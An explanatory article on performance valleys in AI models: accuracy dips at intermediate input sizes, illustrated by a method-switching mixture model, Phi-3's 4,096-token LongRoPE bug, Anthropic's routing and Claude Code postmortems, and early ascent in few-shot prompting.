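# Performance Valleys in AI Models and Why Sparse Evaluations Miss Them

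## How changing methods can produce a dip in the middle

A performance valley is a range of inputs on which an AI system does worse than on either side of that range. The system handles small or easy inputs well, fails more often on medium ones, and then recovers on larger or harder ones. A good result on a very long input therefore doesn't imply equally good results on all shorter ones, as it would if accuracy only ever fell as a task grew.

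A valley can arise when a system switches methods too late. The system may have a quick method that works on small inputs and a slower one that works on a much wider range, but keep using the quick one on inputs too large for it.

### Lengths, accuracy curves and their shapes

Much of the evidence concerns large language models, which read and write text in small units called tokens. OpenAI estimates that a token is about four characters of English, so 100 tokens make about 75 words. The context length of a request is the number of tokens the model has available at once, and the context window is the maximum. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the window to working memory and counts the model's own output towards it. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists 1 million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, or about 750,000 words. Because context lengths vary so widely,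 it is convenient to measure the distance between them in doublings, or octaves. For example, 8,000 to 16,000 tokens is one octave, and so is 500,000 to 1 million.

An accuracy curve plots the share of correct answers against the size of the input. Size can mean context length, the number of digits in a sum, the number of worked examples in the prompt or the difficulty of a problem. Testers run the system only at a chosen set of sizes, called the evaluation grid, and estimate the rest of the curve by eye. A single result is a grid with one point. For example, Anthropic's *Kontextfenster mit 1 Mio. Tokens* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% on MRCR v2, a test of recall from long inputs, at 1 million tokens. We can't tell from that score how the same model does at 100,000 or 400,000 tokens.

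A valley is a range where performance is lower than on either side. A cliff is a sharp fall with no recovery beyond it. *BeyondBench* (2025), a set of algorithmic puzzles of adjustable size, contains good candidates for cliffs. Models solved 80–90% of 4×4 Sudoku grids but under 10% of 9×9 grids, and most open models could solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with three to five disks but failed completely with six or more. A fall can only be called a cliff within the range tested, because performance might recover beyond it.

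*Quantifying Generalization Complexity for Large Language Models* (Qi, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "generalization valley" for a different pattern, in which the gap between a model's accuracy on familiar inputs and its accuracy on unfamiliar ones is widest at middling complexity. Past that point the gap narrows because both accuracies fall, and neither recovers as it would in a valley as defined above.

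### Heuristics, general methods and the hand-off between them

Most people know 6 × 7 by heart and work out 4,837 × 692 on paper. Recall is a heuristic that takes little effort and is accurate on small or familiar inputs. Long multiplication is a general method that takes more effort and can go wrong at each step, but it still works for numbers too large to multiply from memory.

Language models use heuristics of this kind. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) concludes that they do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many small rules that each respond to a pattern in the numbers. One neuron's rule, for example, covers results between 4 and 6. Current systems come closest to a general method when they reason explicitly, writing out intermediate steps before answering. Many recent models can either reason first or answer directly. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude does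 one or the other on each request, depending on how complex the input appears, and an "effort" setting moves the threshold.

A regime is a range of inputs over which a system uses one method, and a hand-off is the change from one method to another as inputs grow or get harder. *HRBench* (Ning, Liu et al., 2026), which compares switching techniques, distinguishes three kinds of system. In the first, the model itself picks the method. In the second, a router picks it before the model starts. In the third, the system begins with a direct answer and switches to reasoning partway through if signs of uncertainty appear.

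The hand-off from one method to another is often gradual. In *When2Think*, Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to choose between direct answers and explicit reasoning, then ran it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems in five levels of difficulty. The share of answers that used reasoning rose from about 0.2 at Level 1 to over 0.7 at Level 5, so the model used both methods at every level, in changing proportions.

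### The mixture model

Those proportions suggest a simple formula. Let *n* be the size of the input, *h(n)* the accuracy of the heuristic at that size, *g(n)* the accuracy of the general method, and *s(n)* the probability that the system uses the general method. The accuracy of the whole system is then

A(n) = (1 − s(n)) h(n) + s(n) g(n).

The natural measure of how badly the system chooses is the switching loss, the gap between the accuracy of the better available method and the accuracy the system achieves:

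switching loss = max(h(n), g(n)) − A(n).

A hypothetical example shows how accuracy can dip at intermediate sizes. Suppose the heuristic is nearly perfect at size 8 and nearly useless at size 32, the general method is right 85% of the time at every size, and the system is slow to switch from the heuristic to the general method.

| Size *n* | Heuristic *h* | General method *g* | Chance of general method *s* | System accuracy *A* | Switching loss |
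|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| 16 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.23 |
| 24 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 32 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.04 |

At size 24, for example, half the attempts use a method that is right 25% of the time and half use one that is right 85% of the time, so overall accuracy is 55%. A tester who tried only sizes 8 and 32 would see accuracy fall from 98% to 81% and report a mild decline, missing the failures on nearly half of the inputs at size 24. How often tests miss a dip like this depends on the spacing between the tested sizes and the width of the dip.

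The general method could have scored 0.85 at size 24, so the dip comes entirely from the timing of the switch. If the heuristic's accuracy falls in a straight line between sizes 8 and 16, the two methods are equally good at about size 11. A system that switched there would score 0.98, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.85 at the four test sizes, so its accuracy would drop once and then stay level. The system in the table does not become equally likely to use either method until size 24, more than twice the size at which the two are equally good.

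The valley remains even if the change is abrupt. If the system switches completely from one method to the other between sizes 16 and 24, the scores are 0.98, 0.60, 0.85 and 0.85. If it switches after size 24 instead, the lowest score falls to 0.25. Switching too early lowers scores without creating a valley. A system that always used the general method would score 0.85 at every size, losing 0.13 at size 8 and nothing at larger sizes.

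A little calculus gives the reason for the asymmetry. The slope of the system's accuracy is

A′ = (1 − s) h′ + s g′ + s′ (g − h).

If neither method improves as inputs grow, the first two terms can never be positive, so any recovery has to come from the third. For a system that moves towards the general method as inputs grow, the third term is positive only where the general method is already better and the system is still switching to it, which means the switch is late.

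The same assumption gives a lower bound on the switching loss that doesn't require knowing *s*. Beyond the valley, the system can be no more accurate than the better method there, and the better method was at least as accurate at the bottom of the valley. The switching loss at the bottom is therefore at least as large as the later rise in accuracy. In the table, accuracy rises by 0.26, from 0.55 to 0.81, and the loss at size 24 is 0.30. The bound can fail if the better method itself dips and recovers, as it may in a hard band, a range of inputs where the problem is harder for most known methods.

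If the general method also fails at larger sizes, the result is a cliff. Suppose *g* falls to 0.45 at size 24 and 0.05 at size 32, while everything else in the table stays the same. The system then scores 0.98, 0.63, 0.35 and 0.05. Its first two scores match those of the system with the valley, so a test that stopped at size 16 could not distinguish the two.

### Why a system might switch late

An AI system often has to choose a method before it starts work on a problem. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) contrasts this with the easier task of deciding when to stop reasoning that is already under way. Partial reasoning provides evidence of how well the work is going, whereas the initial choice has to rely on the input alone, which can look easy without being so. The study applied techniques that work well for stopping to the initial choice and concluded that this choice remains highly challenging.

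Explicit reasoning is also slow and expensive, so developers train models to do without it where they can, and this training can go too far. Shim and colleagues found that AdaptThink, an earlier method for teaching a model when to reason, gave too little reasoning to hard problems. Petty et al. (2026) even found reasoning models that used fewer reasoning tokens as a task became more complex, and Anthropic notes that Claude's thinking per request tends to decrease as a conversation grows longer. If reasoning is the better method at those sizes, a falling *s* lowers accuracy further and produces no recovery, so a poor hand-off may not produce a valley.

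### How well the mixture model fits real systems

The published model most similar to the formula comes from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025). They trained small transformers (the type of network behind language models) on artificial tasks such as linear regression, then described each network's predictions as a weighted average of two ideal predictors, one that had memorized the training tasks and one that handled any task of the same kind. With three fitted constants, their model explained on average 97% of the variance in the regression networks' predictions, and the weight shifted fastest near the point where the two predictors were equally favoured. This is good evidence that one network can blend two methods and move quickly between them, but it provides little evidence about the effect of input length, since the weight in these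 experiments varied with the amount of training and the diversity of training tasks.

*OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3, a family of production-scale open models from Alibaba, with and without reasoning. On simple questions, the models averaged 94.5% without reasoning and 97.0% with it. On hard questions, they averaged 13.7% without it and 45.9% with it. A router that classified questions as simple or complex and picked the mode accordingly scored 95.9% on the simple questions and 41.7% on the hard ones, a switching loss of 1.1 and 4.2 points compared with always using reasoning.

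These figures allow a rough check of the formula. Solving it for *s* implies that the router chose reasoning for about 56% of the simple questions and 87% of the hard ones. Token counts give separate estimates of 57% and 91%, because reasoning uses far more tokens. The two sets of estimates are close enough to suggest that a plain mixture describes an outside router fairly well. However, two levels of difficulty are too few to reveal a valley. Reasoning was also more accurate on both sets of questions, so the reason to answer simple questions directly is to save tokens, which switching loss doesn't take into account.

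Other results fit the formula less well, since it requires a system's accuracy to lie between those of its two methods. Ning and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B on 198 graduate-level science questions and got 53.0% without reasoning, 54.5% with it, and 63.1% when a prompt let the model choose. The prompt may have changed how the model reasoned, or the model may have chosen well question by question. The formula assumes that, among inputs of the same size, the choice of method is unrelated to which method would succeed on each input. A system that can tell which method would succeed may beat both of its methods, and its switching loss is then negative.

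Research on algorithm selection, the problem of picking the best program for each input, therefore uses a stricter standard. *ASlib* (2015), a library of benchmarks for the field, scores a selector by its "misclassification penalty", the difference in performance between the program it chose and the best program for that input. The ideal in *Automated Algorithm Selection* (2018), a survey, is likewise a hypothetical selector that always picks the best program, and *Graph Neural Network-based Algorithm Selection for the Traveling Salesman Problem* (2026) still measures its results against that ideal. Switching loss is less strict because it compares averages at each size, but a tester can compute it from accuracy curves alone.

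The two methods may also be less distinct than they are in the formula, because switching reasoning off can suppress it only partly. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that Qwen3-8B, on a set of competition problems, still wrote 4,062 tokens on average with reasoning off, compared with 11,394 with it on. Its accuracy was 24% with reasoning off and 63% with it on.

The larger difficulty is that an accuracy curve does not show which method produced it. *SHAPE of Thinking* (2026) compared solutions to difficult competition problems with solutions to altered versions of the same problems. Accuracy fell on the harder versions, but the mix of techniques also shifted, even in the opening steps. Other researchers had taken the fall as a sign that models were reusing the old technique where it no longer applied. Given that shift, we cannot infer from a fall in accuracy that a system kept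 its method or, by the same logic, from a recovery that it switched. The mixture model illustrates how a valley could arise. Applying it to a real case requires evidence that accuracy falls and then recovers by more than noise would explain, and evidence from the software, the written reasoning or the network's internals that the system changed method in or near that band.

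## A switch built into the software: Phi-3 at 4,096 tokens

Microsoft's Phi-3-mini-128k, a small open language model from 2024, encodes the order of tokens with one set of numbers in texts of up to 4,096 tokens and another set in longer texts. This threshold is written in its public code. In mid-2024, users found that replies that crossed it partway through turned into gibberish. Prompts well below the threshold didn't cause the problem and, judging by the code, neither did prompts already above it.

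### How rotary position encoding works

A transformer uses a step called attention to set how much each token draws on earlier ones. For every token, the model computes two lists of numbers, a query and a key. It multiplies the later token's query by the earlier token's key, entry by entry, and adds up the results. The larger the total, the more the later token draws on the earlier one. This total doesn't depend on word order, so the model needs some other way to tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".

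Rotary position encoding, or RoPE, supplies the order by rotation. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow on a flat sheet, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. A query at position *m* turns by *m*θ and a key at position *n* by *n*θ. The match between two arrows depends on their lengths and the angle between them, and the rotations change that angle by

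mθ − nθ = (m − n)θ.

Only the distance between the tokens remains. A word ten tokens back gets the same treatment at position 50 as at position 4,000.

Each pair turns at its own speed. *LongRoPE2* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual formula for this speed, θᵢ = 10,000^(−2i/d), where *i* numbers the pairs from zero and *d* is the length of the query. In Phi-3-mini *d* is 96, which makes 48 pairs. The fastest completes a turn about every 6 tokens and the slowest every 51,861, so within 4,096 tokens the slowest pair covers about 8% of a turn. On a much longer text it reaches angles that did not occur in training, and the model's predictions can become as poor as those of an untrained model.

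### Why LongRoPE keeps two sets of scalings

The standard remedy is to slow the rotation by dividing each θᵢ by a scaling factor, which keeps the angles in a long text within the range covered in training. Extending a 4,096-token window to 128k tokens requires a factor of at least 32 for the slow pairs. But slower rotation also brings the angles for positions in a short text closer together, which makes it harder for the model to tell neighbouring tokens apart.

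Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LongRoPE*, measured this loss of short-input performance on Llama 2, an open model from Meta, after stretching its window from 4,096 tokens to about 2 million. They searched for a second, gentler set of factors to use on short inputs. In one version of the model, these factors raised average accuracy on standard benchmarks from 49.3% to 52.9%. They also cut perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 4.16 to 3.71 at 4,096 tokens. Neither set was best at every length, which is a good reason to switch between them.

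Ding and colleagues note in their conference slides that Microsoft used LongRoPE in its long-context Phi-3 models. Each model comes with two lists, `short_factor` and `long_factor`. A user called J22, in *Continue the discussion*, quotes the code that chooses between them. It uses the long factors if the highest position so far, plus one, exceeds the original window, and the short factors otherwise. J22 believed that an earlier version had never used the long factors and that the switch was added to fix this. In the mixture model, *s* jumps from 0 to 1 at 4,096 tokens, and the change doesn't have to be inferred from an accuracy curve.

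### What went wrong partway through a reply

A language model writes one token at a time. To avoid repeating work at every step, the software stores the keys of all earlier tokens in a cache, already rotated. Suppose a prompt has 4,000 tokens and the reply has 500. The software rotates the first 4,096 keys at the short scaling's speed, θ. Once the text passes 4,096 tokens, it rotates new queries at the long scaling's speed, θ′, but the old keys stay in the cache as they were. The angle between a new query and an old key is now

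mθ′ − nθ = (m − n)θ′ − n(θ − θ′).

The first term on the right is the correct angle under the long scaling. The second is an error that grows with the position of the key, so the match no longer depends on distance alone.

For example, suppose a slow pair turns by 0.001 radians per token under the short scaling and 0.0005 under the long one (illustrative values, not Phi-3's own). A query at position 4,100 and a key at position 4,000 should differ by 0.05 radians under the long scaling. The mixed calculation gives 4,100 × 0.0005 − 4,000 × 0.001 = −1.95. That is the angle for a key 3,900 tokens after the query, which never occurs because the model only attends to earlier tokens. For a key at position 100, the error is just 0.05 radians. In slow pairs like this one, the error is largest for the text just before the switch, which usually matters most for finishing a sentence.

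Users reported symptoms that fit this explanation. In *When input tokens < 4096 but total input+output tokens >4096 the model*, a discussion einsteiner1983 opened on the model's page, one user wrote that whenever a prompt slightly below 4,096 tokens led to a reply that crossed the boundary, everything after the boundary was "completely gibberish". The same user ran the prompt in llama.cpp, a separate program for running open models, and got normal text in a short test. Someone at Nvidia had suspected the company's own software, but then saw the same fault in the standard version. The best evidence about the cause is that the incoherent output stopped when one participant removed the short factors altogether, which changed only the scaling.

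J22 had already reached a similar conclusion by experiment, reporting in *clarification on the usage of `short_factor` and `long_factor`* that either set worked alone but that mixing them did not. A Microsoft employee agreed and called the boundary a "point of pain", because the software can't determine in advance how long a reply will be. The employee felt that keeping the short factors for a reply that unexpectedly ran long would be less reliable than switching.

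Phi-3's output was worse than either method would have produced alone, whereas the accuracy of the hypothetical system in the mixture model always lies between that of its two methods. The harm in Phi-3 came from carrying old keys across the switch, rather than from switching late as in the hypothetical system. Moving the threshold would therefore only have moved the failing band.

Evidence for the recovery is more indirect. J22 pointed out that a prompt of 5,000 tokens gets the long factors at every position, including the first 4,096, so all its keys and queries use the same factors. Shang and colleagues tested their own LongRoPE version of Phi-3-mini on RULER, a set of 13 synthetic long-text tasks. It scored 88.4 at 4k tokens and 83.2 at 8k, so long scaling does work past the boundary. However, none of these sources plots accuracy against prompt length across the band. The code, the arithmetic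 and the user reports together are strong evidence that a true valley existed, but they give little indication of how deep it was.

### Which prompts fail and which tests miss them

A reply crosses the boundary if the prompt has at most 4,096 tokens and the prompt and reply together have more. With *G* output tokens, prompts therefore fail if they are between 4,096 − *G* and 4,096 tokens long, give or take a token. For *G* = 500, the band runs from 3,596 to 4,096 tokens and is log₂(4,096 / 3,596), or about 0.19, octaves wide.

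| Output tokens *G* | Failing prompt lengths | Width in octaves | Share of the reply past the boundary, for a 4,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4,086–4,096 | 0.004 | 0% |
| 100 | 3,996–4,096 | 0.04 | 4% |
| 500 | 3,596–4,096 | 0.19 | 81% |
| 2,000 | 2,096–4,096 | 0.97 | 95% |

Within the band, longer prompts spoil more of the reply. With 500 output tokens, a prompt of 3,600 tokens spoils only the last few words, while a prompt of 4,090 spoils nearly all of it. At 4,097 tokens the problem disappears because the software uses the long factors from the start.

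An evaluation grid of 1,000, 2,000, 8,000 and 32,000 tokens misses the band at every output length in the table. Adding a point at 4,000 helps only if the replies are long enough to cross 4,096. A multiple-choice question with a one-word answer or a request to find a number hidden in a document would still pass at 4,000 tokens. A test labelled "4k" is ambiguous. If the prompt alone fills 4,096 tokens, almost the whole reply is past the boundary, but if the tester counts the reply towards the 4,096, the text never crosses it.

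The tests in *LongRoPE* would probably have missed this fault. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts an existing text, which software normally processes in one pass with one set of factors, so no stale keys are left over. The reply in the paper's retrieval test was a five-digit number, which is so short that the band is only a few tokens wide. A tester who had read the switching code could have found the fault by generating one long reply to a 4,000-token prompt.

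### The fixes and what they cost

The most direct repair is to discard the old keys at the boundary and recompute them under the long scaling. Shang and colleagues describe this for LongRoPE2, where the switch depends on the combined length of prompt and reply. The model has to pause to reprocess about 4,000 tokens, once per reply that crosses the boundary. Microsoft told users in einsteiner1983's discussion that Phi-3.5, the next release, had addressed the fault and that a correction to Hugging Face's Transformers library was under way. Phi-3.5-vision, a related model that reads images, had the same switching code. In *fix_rope_scaling*, haipingwu proposed changing it there and adding a check on the cache before each generation step.

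Other developers avoided the switch by fixing the choice of factors before generation starts. In llama.cpp, liuwei-git (2024) made the choice depend only on the context size the user sets, which explains why the same prompt caused no trouble there. Similarly, vLLM, a program for serving models to many users at once, uses the long factors for every request, however short, if the configured maximum exceeds the original window. It prints a warning that this comes "at the cost of some performance degradation for shorter sequences".

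This is equivalent to switching too early in the mixture model. It removes the valley but makes results slightly worse on everything below 4,096 tokens. The warning gives no figure for the loss. Ding and colleagues' 3.6-point difference on Llama 2 is a rough guide, but it probably overstates the loss for Phi-3, because they had stretched Llama 2's window 512-fold, compared with 32-fold for Phi-3.

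Shang and colleagues provide a second estimate. They trained one version of Phi-3-mini with a separate encoding for short texts and another with a single rescaled encoding throughout. The first scored 73.6% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and the second scored 64.7%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the scores were 70.1% and 66.6%. The gaps were smaller for the larger Llama 3 8B, at 2.4 and 0.4 points. These figures combine the effects of training and encoding, so they don't show how much accuracy vLLM's users lose, but they suggest that short replies may be less accurate even when they are coherent. The user who removed the short factors saw no gibberish below 4,096 tokens, but that is a much weaker check than a benchmark score.

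Fixing the factors in advance also makes results depend on a setting unrelated to the prompt. A tester who runs vLLM with a maximum of 4,096 tokens measures the short scaling, while a company that deploys the same model with a maximum of 128k gets the long scaling. The setting can also affect routine software tests. In August 2025, moraxu (2025) repaired a failing test of Phi-4-mini, a later model, in Nvidia's software by setting the maximum to 4,096 so that the test would use the short factors. Passing that test gives no evidence about how the model performs with the long factors.

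Modular, which also makes software for running models, documents a different method for Phi-3.5 in *LongRoPERotaryEmbedding*. A single table applies the short factors to positions up to the original limit and the long factors to positions beyond it. By the derivation above, this would mix the two scalings in every text longer than the limit, including texts that start with a long prompt. Unless another part of the software compensates, we should expect a cliff instead of a valley.

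### Anthropic's routing error of August 2025

Engineers also build switches outside the model, in routers that send each request to one of several models or servers. A router that picks one destination for a whole reply can't leave part of the reply under the wrong encoding, but it can pick the wrong destination. The router that Aggarwal and colleagues tested lost a few points by estimating difficulty incorrectly. In August 2025, a more basic error at Anthropic sent short requests to servers meant for long ones.

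Anthropic published a postmortem on this and two other bugs that September. An unofficial summary, *a postmortem of three recent issues*, gives the sequence of events. On August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began reaching servers configured for the upcoming 1-million-token context window. This affected about 0.8% of the model's requests at first. On August 29, a change to Anthropic's load balancing sent more requests to those servers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) puts the share at 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Routing was also "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users were affected much more than average.

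Anthropic admitted that its evaluations had not captured what users were reporting. One reason it gave, quoted by Willison (2025) in *Anthropic*, was that "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes". This is plausible for tests that score only the final result of a long task, since the model can correct an early mistake before then. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. According to InfoQ, the three bugs produced different symptoms on different hardware, and Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations in more places.

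The low initial rate of misrouting would have made the problem hard to detect in any case. Even if every misrouted request had failed completely, average accuracy would have fallen by no more than 0.8 percentage points. A test of 100 independently routed requests would have had a 45% chance of including no misrouted requests.

Two identical short prompts could get different treatment depending on which server received them. This was not a valley by length, and the published accounts don't show accuracy falling over a middle range of lengths and recovering beyond it. Testing more closely spaced prompt lengths would not have helped much. Finding the fault required sending enough requests through the live system and recording which server answered each one.

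### Switches in 2026 products

Anthropic may have continued to handle long requests separately into 2026. In January it posted an incident notice titled *Elevated error rates on Sonnet 4.5 1M context* (2026), which suggests that long-context requests could still fail when shorter ones did not. This is weak evidence, because the title includes neither a threshold nor a description of how the servers divide the work.

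A switch related to difficulty is better documented. Claude's effort setting helps determine when and how much the model reasons, and each product has a default. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how Anthropic lowered the default in its coding tool from high to medium on March 4, 2026, to cut delays. Internal tests had shown only slightly worse results for most tasks. Users found the tool less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7. It did not publish results by difficulty, so we can't tell whether tasks of middling difficulty suffered most.

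The same postmortem describes a switch with a fixed threshold in idle time. From March 26, Claude Code was supposed to clear the model's older reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it kept clearing the reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, and the model became forgetful and repetitive. Code reviews, automated tests and internal use all missed the fault, which appeared only in sessions left idle. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on April 10. The drop was a cliff rather than a valley, because a session left idle for five hours did no better than one left for two.

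## A few examples can be worse than none: learning from the prompt

Phi-3 changed methods at a threshold that engineers had written into its code. A language model can also change methods without one, depending on how many worked examples the prompt contains. A user who wants reviews sorted into positive and negative can paste in a few correctly labeled reviews, and the model infers the task without further training. Testers call a prompt zero-shot if it has none of these in-context examples, one-shot if it has one, and few-shot or many-shot if it has more.

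More examples in a prompt do not always help. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, reports results on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, call this pattern "early ascent", because the error rises before it falls, and offer a mathematical explanation.

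### Retrieving a known task and learning a new one

A model can use examples in two ways. In task retrieval, it recognizes a task from its training and applies what it already knows. In task learning, it works out the rule from the examples. Wrong labels help to tell the two apart, because a model that is learning from the labels would do much worse with them. Lin and Lee cite a 2022 experiment by Min and colleagues in which up to 32 examples with random labels worked almost as well as correctly labelled ones.

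Retrieval needs few examples, but it can pick the wrong task. Lin and Lee showed GPT-3.5 the question "What is the color of apple?" with its Korean translation, followed by the same question about a banana. The model answered the second question in Korean, saying that bananas are yellow, instead of translating it.

The networks that Wurgaft and colleagues trained blended two methods of this kind. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, studied how small transformers trained on rolls of biased dice store such methods. For dice seen in training, the network's internal state was close to a weighted average of its patterns for the known dice, with more weight on those that fitted the rolls. For new dice, the network relied on statistics of the rolls, which it stored almost separately from those patterns. This second method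 emerged only if training included enough different dice.

*Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that the two methods also compete during training, and that models learned less well from examples when the competition was stronger. Deliberately combining the methods let two small models outperform one more than twice as large, so models may not combine them well by default.

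### A mixture of known tasks

Lin and Lee reduce each task to a straight-line rule with its own typical inputs. Inputs scatter around a mean μ, and each label is the input times a slope *w*, plus noise. Tasks come in groups, and group *m* makes up a share π_m of the training data, with tasks clustered around a typical mean μ_m and slope w_m. These shares and clusters form a mixture prior, which describes how likely different tasks are before the model sees any examples in the prompt. The analysis assumes the model uses Bayes' rule to predict as well as possible given this prior.

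The examples then change the mixture in two ways:

- **Re-weighting.** Each group's share changes from π_m to a new weight p_m, which is larger if the inputs and labels in the prompt are typical of that group. This is task retrieval.
- **Shifting.** Each group's typical slope moves from w_m towards the slope that fits the examples. This is task learning.

The prediction for a new input is that input times the weighted average of the shifted slopes. With a single input variable and noise-free examples of true slope w\*, the distance from a group's shifted slope to the true one after *k* examples is

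(w_m − w\*) / (1 + kδq),

where *q* is the average squared input and δ is the variance of slopes within a group divided by the variance of the label noise in training. If groups are tight or training labels are noisy, δ is small and slopes shift slowly. Weights can still change quickly, so retrieval usually dominates first and learning takes over gradually.

### A worked example with two tasks

Suppose 80% of training tasks have inputs around −1 and slopes around +1, and the other 20% have inputs around +1 and slopes around −1. In a new prompt, every example has input 1 and label 1, and the model has to predict the label for another input of 1, which is also 1. The inputs are misleading because they are typical of the rarer group, while the labels imply a slope of +1, which is typical of the common group.

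Let the standard deviation be 2 for inputs, 1 for slopes within a group and 4 for label noise. Bayes' rule gives the log odds of the misleading group as

ln(0.2/0.8) + (k + 1)/2 − 2k/(16 + k).

The second term is the evidence from the inputs, including the one to be labelled, and it grows steadily. The third is the evidence from the labels, and it cannot exceed 2 because slopes vary within each group. If *p* is the resulting weight on the misleading group, the prediction is off by 2p/(1 + k/16). This error grows as retrieval goes wrong and shrinks as learning proceeds.

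| Examples *k* | Weight on misleading group | Its shifted slope | Prediction (correct: 1) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | −1.00 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.38 | −0.88 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.67 | −0.60 | −0.07 | 1.15 |
| 8 | 0.92 | −0.33 | −0.23 | 1.51 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 32 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| 128 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.05 |

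The model never switches back to the right group. It recovers because the wrong group's slope moves towards the right answer. Unlike in the mixture model, the recovery doesn't require a late switch, because learning improves with every example. The size of the recovery therefore gives no lower bound on the switching loss.

Testers who tried different numbers of examples could reach opposite conclusions about whether to use them. A comparison of zero-shot and one-shot prompts would suggest that examples do slight harm. Eight examples would produce more than four times the zero-shot error, which might lead a tester to give up on examples altogether, while 128 would remove most of the error. Someone who tried only 0 and 128 would miss the valley, even though it runs from 1 to 38 examples, more than five octaves.

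A test can easily land in a valley this wide, but only with the right kind of prompt. An optimal predictor can't get worse with more examples when its performance is averaged over tasks in the proportions found in training, since it could always ignore the extra examples. Early ascent therefore requires prompts that are unusual for the training data, and a test made up mostly of typical prompts could hide it in the average.

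### The early ascent theorem

Lin and Lee's theorem generalizes this pattern. Each known group's mismatch is how far its typical inputs and labels are from those in the prompt, relative to the noise. As examples accumulate, the model retrieves the group with the smallest total mismatch. If relying entirely on that group gives a larger error than having no examples, and training tasks cluster tightly enough around their group's centre, then the expected error is higher at some number of examples than with none. The theorem guarantees only this rise. The later fall follows from a separate bound, by which the error eventually shrinks at least as fast as 1/k² if the labels in the prompt are noise-free.

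Their numerical demonstration uses groups much like those above, but equally common and much tighter. In the version with one input variable, the mismatch per example is 1 for the misleading group and 2 for the correct one, so each example multiplies the odds of the misleading group by about *e*, or 2.7. The odds are already about 7 to 1 with no examples, because the input to be labelled is misleading. With two examples, they reach about 55 to 1. Retrieval dominated up to about 32 examples and raised the error, then learning lowered it. The recovery can be very slow. By the shifting formula, the misleading group's slope takes about 800 examples to get halfway to the true one.

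Lin and Lee also found early ascent in small transformers that they trained on curved rules and on sequences of discrete tokens. This is good evidence that early ascent doesn't depend on straight lines or on exact Bayesian calculation. However, they designed the training data to produce the effect.

### Evidence from GPT-3 and GPT-4

Lin and Lee's experiments on large language models test a related prediction rather than early ascent itself. If the labels in the prompt are slightly wrong, retrieval should help the model find the familiar task at first, and learning should later make it copy the errors. They gave GPT-4 addition problems with a question mark in place of the plus sign and answers that were always one too high, such as 73 (?) 80 = 154. The table shows the share of replies that matched ordinary addition and the share that matched addition plus one.

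| Examples | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sum | 25.0% | 63.8% | 66.1% | 50.7% | 20.7% | 14.9% |
| Sum plus one | 0.0% | 1.7% | 4.1% | 39.5% | 75.6% | 83.2% |

This is strong evidence of a hand-off, because the answers show which rule the model used. Accuracy on the rule in the examples rose at every step, so this isn't a valley. With no examples, the model had no way to guess that rule, so there was no initial high accuracy to lose. Lin and Lee found a similar hand-off on five classification datasets with random labels, using Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8×7B, two sizes of Llama 2 and GPT-4. Errors began to rise once the prompt contained enough examples.

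GPT-3's LAMBADA scores, cited as an example of early ascent in a real language model, are weak evidence for it. The one-shot and few-shot prompts presented the passage as a fill-in-the-blank exercise, but the zero-shot prompt did not. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* suggests that models may need several examples to recognize the fill-in-the-blank pattern. The 3.7-point drop from zero to one example could therefore come from the change in format, and a fair comparison would have used the same format throughout. On three question-answering tests, GPT-3's accuracy rose with one example and rose again with several.

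### Whether newer models still show the dip

The closest match in a more recent model comes from Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*. They had five models sort 200 news articles into four categories, and scored them by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both misses and false alarms. Llama 3.3 70B scored as follows:

| Examples | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
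| Corrected scoring | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.715 | 0.785 | 0.781 |
| Original scoring | 0.796 | 0.542 | 0.366 | 0.304 | 0.256 | 0.513 |

With corrected scoring, the 95% confidence intervals at two and five examples don't overlap, so both the fall and the partial recovery look real for these prompts. The original scoring program failed to read up to 76% of the replies, which made the valley look much deeper and put its lowest point at five examples instead of two. Some of the remaining dip may still come from scoring, because the corrected program accepts the first category name it finds, which in a wordy reply may not be the model's answer.

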